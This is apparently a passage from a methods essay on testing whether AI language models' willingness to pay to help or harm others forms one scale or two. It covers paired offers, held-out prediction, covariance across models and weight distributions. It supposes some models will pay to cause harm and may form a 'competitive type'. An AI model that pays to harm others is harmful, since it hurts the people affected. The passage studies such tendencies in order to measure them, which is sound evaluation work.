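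Asking for both decisions in one conversation would distinguish these cases. The model with the changing weight would never accept both offers, a model that accepted or rejected each offer at random would accept both about a quarter of the time, and the influencer would always accept both. The order of the two questions should vary, in case the first answer affects the second.

Researchers could then compare the two models by how well they predict new answers. They would fit both to the same subset of questions, one with a single weight for each position and the other with separate limits for helping and harming, then use each to predict the remaining answers. Abels and colleagues keep all repetitions of a scenario together when they split their data, because otherwise a model could do well by predicting answers it had already been fitted to. If the model with separate limits predicted better,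 that would be evidence for two tendencies rather than one.

Two tendencies still need not be a taste for helping and a taste for harming. They could also come from a taste for influence, i, combined with a weight b. The highest price the agent will pay is then H = i + b to help and S = i − b to harm, which gives

i = (H + S)/2 and b = (H − S)/2.

An agent that pays up to 0.9 to help and up to 0.5 to harm could therefore have a taste for helping of 0.9 and a separate taste for harming of 0.5, or a taste for influence of 0.7 and a mildly kind weight of 0.2. We can't tell which description is right by asking a single agent more questions of this kind.

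### One scale or two across models

Comparing many models provides evidence that a single model cannot. If i and b are unrelated across models, the covariance of the two limits is

Cov(H, S) = Var(i) − Var(b).

If i, the taste for influence, is zero for every model, the correlation is −1, as the continuum claim predicts. If models differ more in i than in their weight, those that pay more to help will also pay more to harm, and the correlation will be positive. If models have separate tastes for helping and harming that vary independently, the correlation will be near zero.

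This comparison works only because the test also offers rewards for harming. A kind model's limit for harming is then negative, equal to minus the reward it would need. Without these rewards, the correlation could be weak simply because few models give anything up to cause harm.

Saponara and colleagues tested eight models, which would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if the true correlation were zero, the observed one could easily fall anywhere between −0.7 and 0.7. Versions of the same model share much of their training, so adding more of them would provide less new information than adding models from other developers.

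Testing the type claim also requires many models, because the claim is about how weights are distributed. If the weights of harmful models were spread evenly between 0 and −1.1, about 18% would stop paying at prices between 0.9 and 1.1, and 59% between 0.25 and 0.9. A separate competitive type would be suggested if far more than 18% stopped between 0.9 and 1.1 and very few stopped between 0.25 and 0.9. Models from several developers would have to show the same gap, because closely related models could cluster just by inheriting the same weight.
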